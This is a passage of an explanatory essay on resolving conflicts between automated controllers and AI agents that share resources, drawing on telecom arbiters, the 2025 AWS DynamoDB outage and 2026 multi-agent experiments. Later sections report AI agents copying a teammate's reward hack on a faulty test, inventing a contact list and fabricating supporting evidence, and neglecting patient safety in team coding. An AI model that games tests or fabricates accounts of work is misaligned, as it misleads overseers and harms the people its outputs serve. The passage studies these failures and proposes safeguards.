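| 22:00 | 15 | Reliability agent: 15 to 22 | 68% | Admit: use has reached 100% |

The emergency exception has to count servers that are still starting. Otherwise the reliability agent could keep requesting more during the three minutes before those servers can help, and the site would again end up with too many.

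Commercial services already use simpler versions of these rules. By default, Kubernetes has a deadband, changing capacity only if the measurement is more than 10% away from its target (Kubernetes, 2025). Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses an arbitration rule that favours reliability. According to its *Dynamic scaling for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling*, when several scaling policies apply at once, the service chooses the one that leaves the most servers. If one policy would remove three of eight servers and another would remove two, the service removes two. But this rule applies only to simultaneous requests. AWS warns that one policy may remove servers before another is ready to, and the other may then add them back.

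This example meets all five conditions. The conflict would be harder to resolve if the cost agent were a language model free to save money in other ways, such as replacing the servers with slower ones. The number of servers would then no longer be the only setting in dispute, and the arbiter's estimate of average use would be wrong.

### Identical controllers can clash too

In October 2025, two copies of one AWS program caused a major outage while trying to do the same job. The programs were ordinary automation, not AI agents. They managed entries in DNS, the system that translates internet names into network addresses, for a database service called DynamoDB. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains what happened:

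1. A planning program regularly produced a new list of the addresses that should receive the database's traffic.
2. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently applied these plans. AWS ran three to make the system more resilient.
3. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, and then ran into unusually long delays.
4. A second copy applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones.
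5. The delayed copy, which did not repeat its check, overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The second copy's clean-up then deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the database in AWS's Northern Virginia region.

The deletion also left the system in a state that none of the copies could repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand. The database returned errors for nearly three hours, and problems in other services lasted until the following afternoon.

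Comparing goals would not have revealed this conflict, because the copies had the same goal. A dwell time might not have prevented it either, since a fixed wait works only if delays stay below a known limit. A better safeguard is to check for newer changes in the same operation that writes the change. In *MPAC*, each agent states which version of a resource its change is based on, so the coordinator can reject the change if the resource has since been updated.

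The outage also set off a feedback loop in AWS's load balancers. The system put new servers into service before their network settings had arrived, so health checks alternated between failing and passing. Automation kept removing working equipment and putting it back. This overloaded the health checks, which slowed down and caused more capacity to be removed. Engineers broke the loop by disabling the automatic removals. AWS then decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer could remove when health checks fail, similar to the limits on large changes proposed for O-RAN.

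AI agents that run on the same model can also clash by making the same choice at the same time. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which 16 agents each had one job to run on either of two simulated servers. Server A could take six jobs per round and server B two. When GPT-6 Luna agents received the previous round's request counts, the same pattern occurred in all 12 groups: all 16 agents first chose A, the ten rejected agents all switched to B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A. The groups finished sooner when the agents didn't receive the counts.

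Hiding information does not always help. When server A failed and later recovered, agents could learn of the recovery from the counts before the official status report showed it. In one version of this test, Claude Haiku 5.5 agents missed 19.8% of their deadlines with the counts and 74.0% without them. For two other models, giving each agent a different number, with no instructions for using it, worked better. The agents spread their requests across both servers and completed more jobs. Telecom dwell times space changes out over time, but these agents needed a way to make different choices in the same round.

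### When every user has an agent

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested teams of agents that shared a resource but each served a different user, and compared them with a single coordinator that served everyone. It covered 77 scenarios in four settings, usually running each scenario 20 times per arrangement. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, with teams whose agents could send messages.

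| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, with patient details arriving over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.6% | 70.2% |

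In the fourth setting, agents placed group orders or bookings, and one user had a special request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. These results favour one large controller, but the coordinator could read every user's request, and separate companies or patients at a clinic may not want to share that much.

Fixed priority worked well for the code queue, where teams otherwise rarely merged the most valuable changes first. When the agents and an added team lead knew the release manager's order, and the lead dropped the last item at the start, the teams reached 97% of the best possible value, slightly above the coordinator's result. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the order alone. The remedy took little effort, but it needed a release manager whose ranking everyone accepted. Paliskara and colleagues also ran each scenario with the team lead only five times.

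Requiring agents to check their messages just before acting helped with group orders. The special request had been sent to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of completed team runs, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47 to 67%. In reruns of failed cases, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73.1% of the time with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, compared with 45.5% without the rule. Applying the rule required no information about any agent's goal. It addressed the same weakness as the AWS failure, in which a program acted on outdated information.

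### Problems without a close telecom counterpart

Unlike an energy-saving xApp, an AI agent sometimes does less work because other agents are present. In the computing-budget setting, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever took an action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this diffusion of responsibility in teams with a common goal. A manager agent divided a programming task among eight coding agents, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, they built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. The researchers tested five models, with about 30 runs for each model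 and arrangement.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than that of the program built by one agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. But stronger models did not always have larger gaps. On a news-recommendation task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, notice the missed patients and try to fix the problem. Accounting for these three behaviours removed 84% of the average gap between the two groups. This is a statistical association, and the model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. The link was also weaker on the news task.

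Group chats and reviews by other agents did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification plus one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. An arbiter that only checked for conflicting changes would have missed the problem, because each agent could finish its own part without interfering with the others.

Language-model agents can also copy one another's bad behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. In the main team experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

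Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats in the shared record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The effect depended on the model and the task. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, while Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. No agent in the large networks cheated on a second problem. Even so, the results suggest changing the telecom design for language-model agents. When an arbiter rejects an xApp's request, the other xApps do not normally learn a new tactic from it, but language-model agents might. It may be safer to keep rejected proposals out of their shared log, and Vaid recommends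 testing this.

Agents may also misreport what they or others have done. In group orders and bookings, an AI judge found at least one unsupported claim about a person in 58% of Opus 5 team runs, though the researchers had not checked the judge against human judgments. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and a Claude agent created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it was not real.

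Telecom has a milder version of this problem in ETSI's scheme, where control loops rate the effects of each other's changes. But an operator can check these ratings against measurements from the base stations. An arbiter for AI agents needs a similar independent check. *LeaseGuard*, for example, records evidence from before and after each action instead of relying only on the agent's description.

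### Is the analogy too weak to guide design?

Critics can argue that telecom methods assume too much knowledge. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026), a paper on power grids, argues that many older methods need one coordinator that knows the state of the whole system and every agent's goals. Independently designed agents may keep their goals private or have only partial information. Critics can also point to the experiments with agent teams, where much of the harm came from inaction, imitation or false claims, which a rule for dividing PRBs does not address.

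This is a good argument against copying a telecom arbiter unchanged. It is weaker against the simpler safeguards, because the unread-message rule and AWS's limit on removals work without a model of anyone's goals, as would a version check. Reid and colleagues list several ways agents differ from human staff, including that they act faster than people can intervene and that many copies can have the same flaw. Both are already true of network controllers, so on these points telecom may be a better guide than the management of people.

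Telecom's lessons apply best where one company owns the agents and can route every change through a single checkpoint. The company can create some of the telecom conditions its system lacks by removing agents' administrator access, setting numerical limits and requiring approval for irreversible actions. It would still need to make somebody responsible for the overall result. On the open internet, nobody can impose these rules on everyone, and telecom offers little help because its arbiters rely on the network operator's authority.
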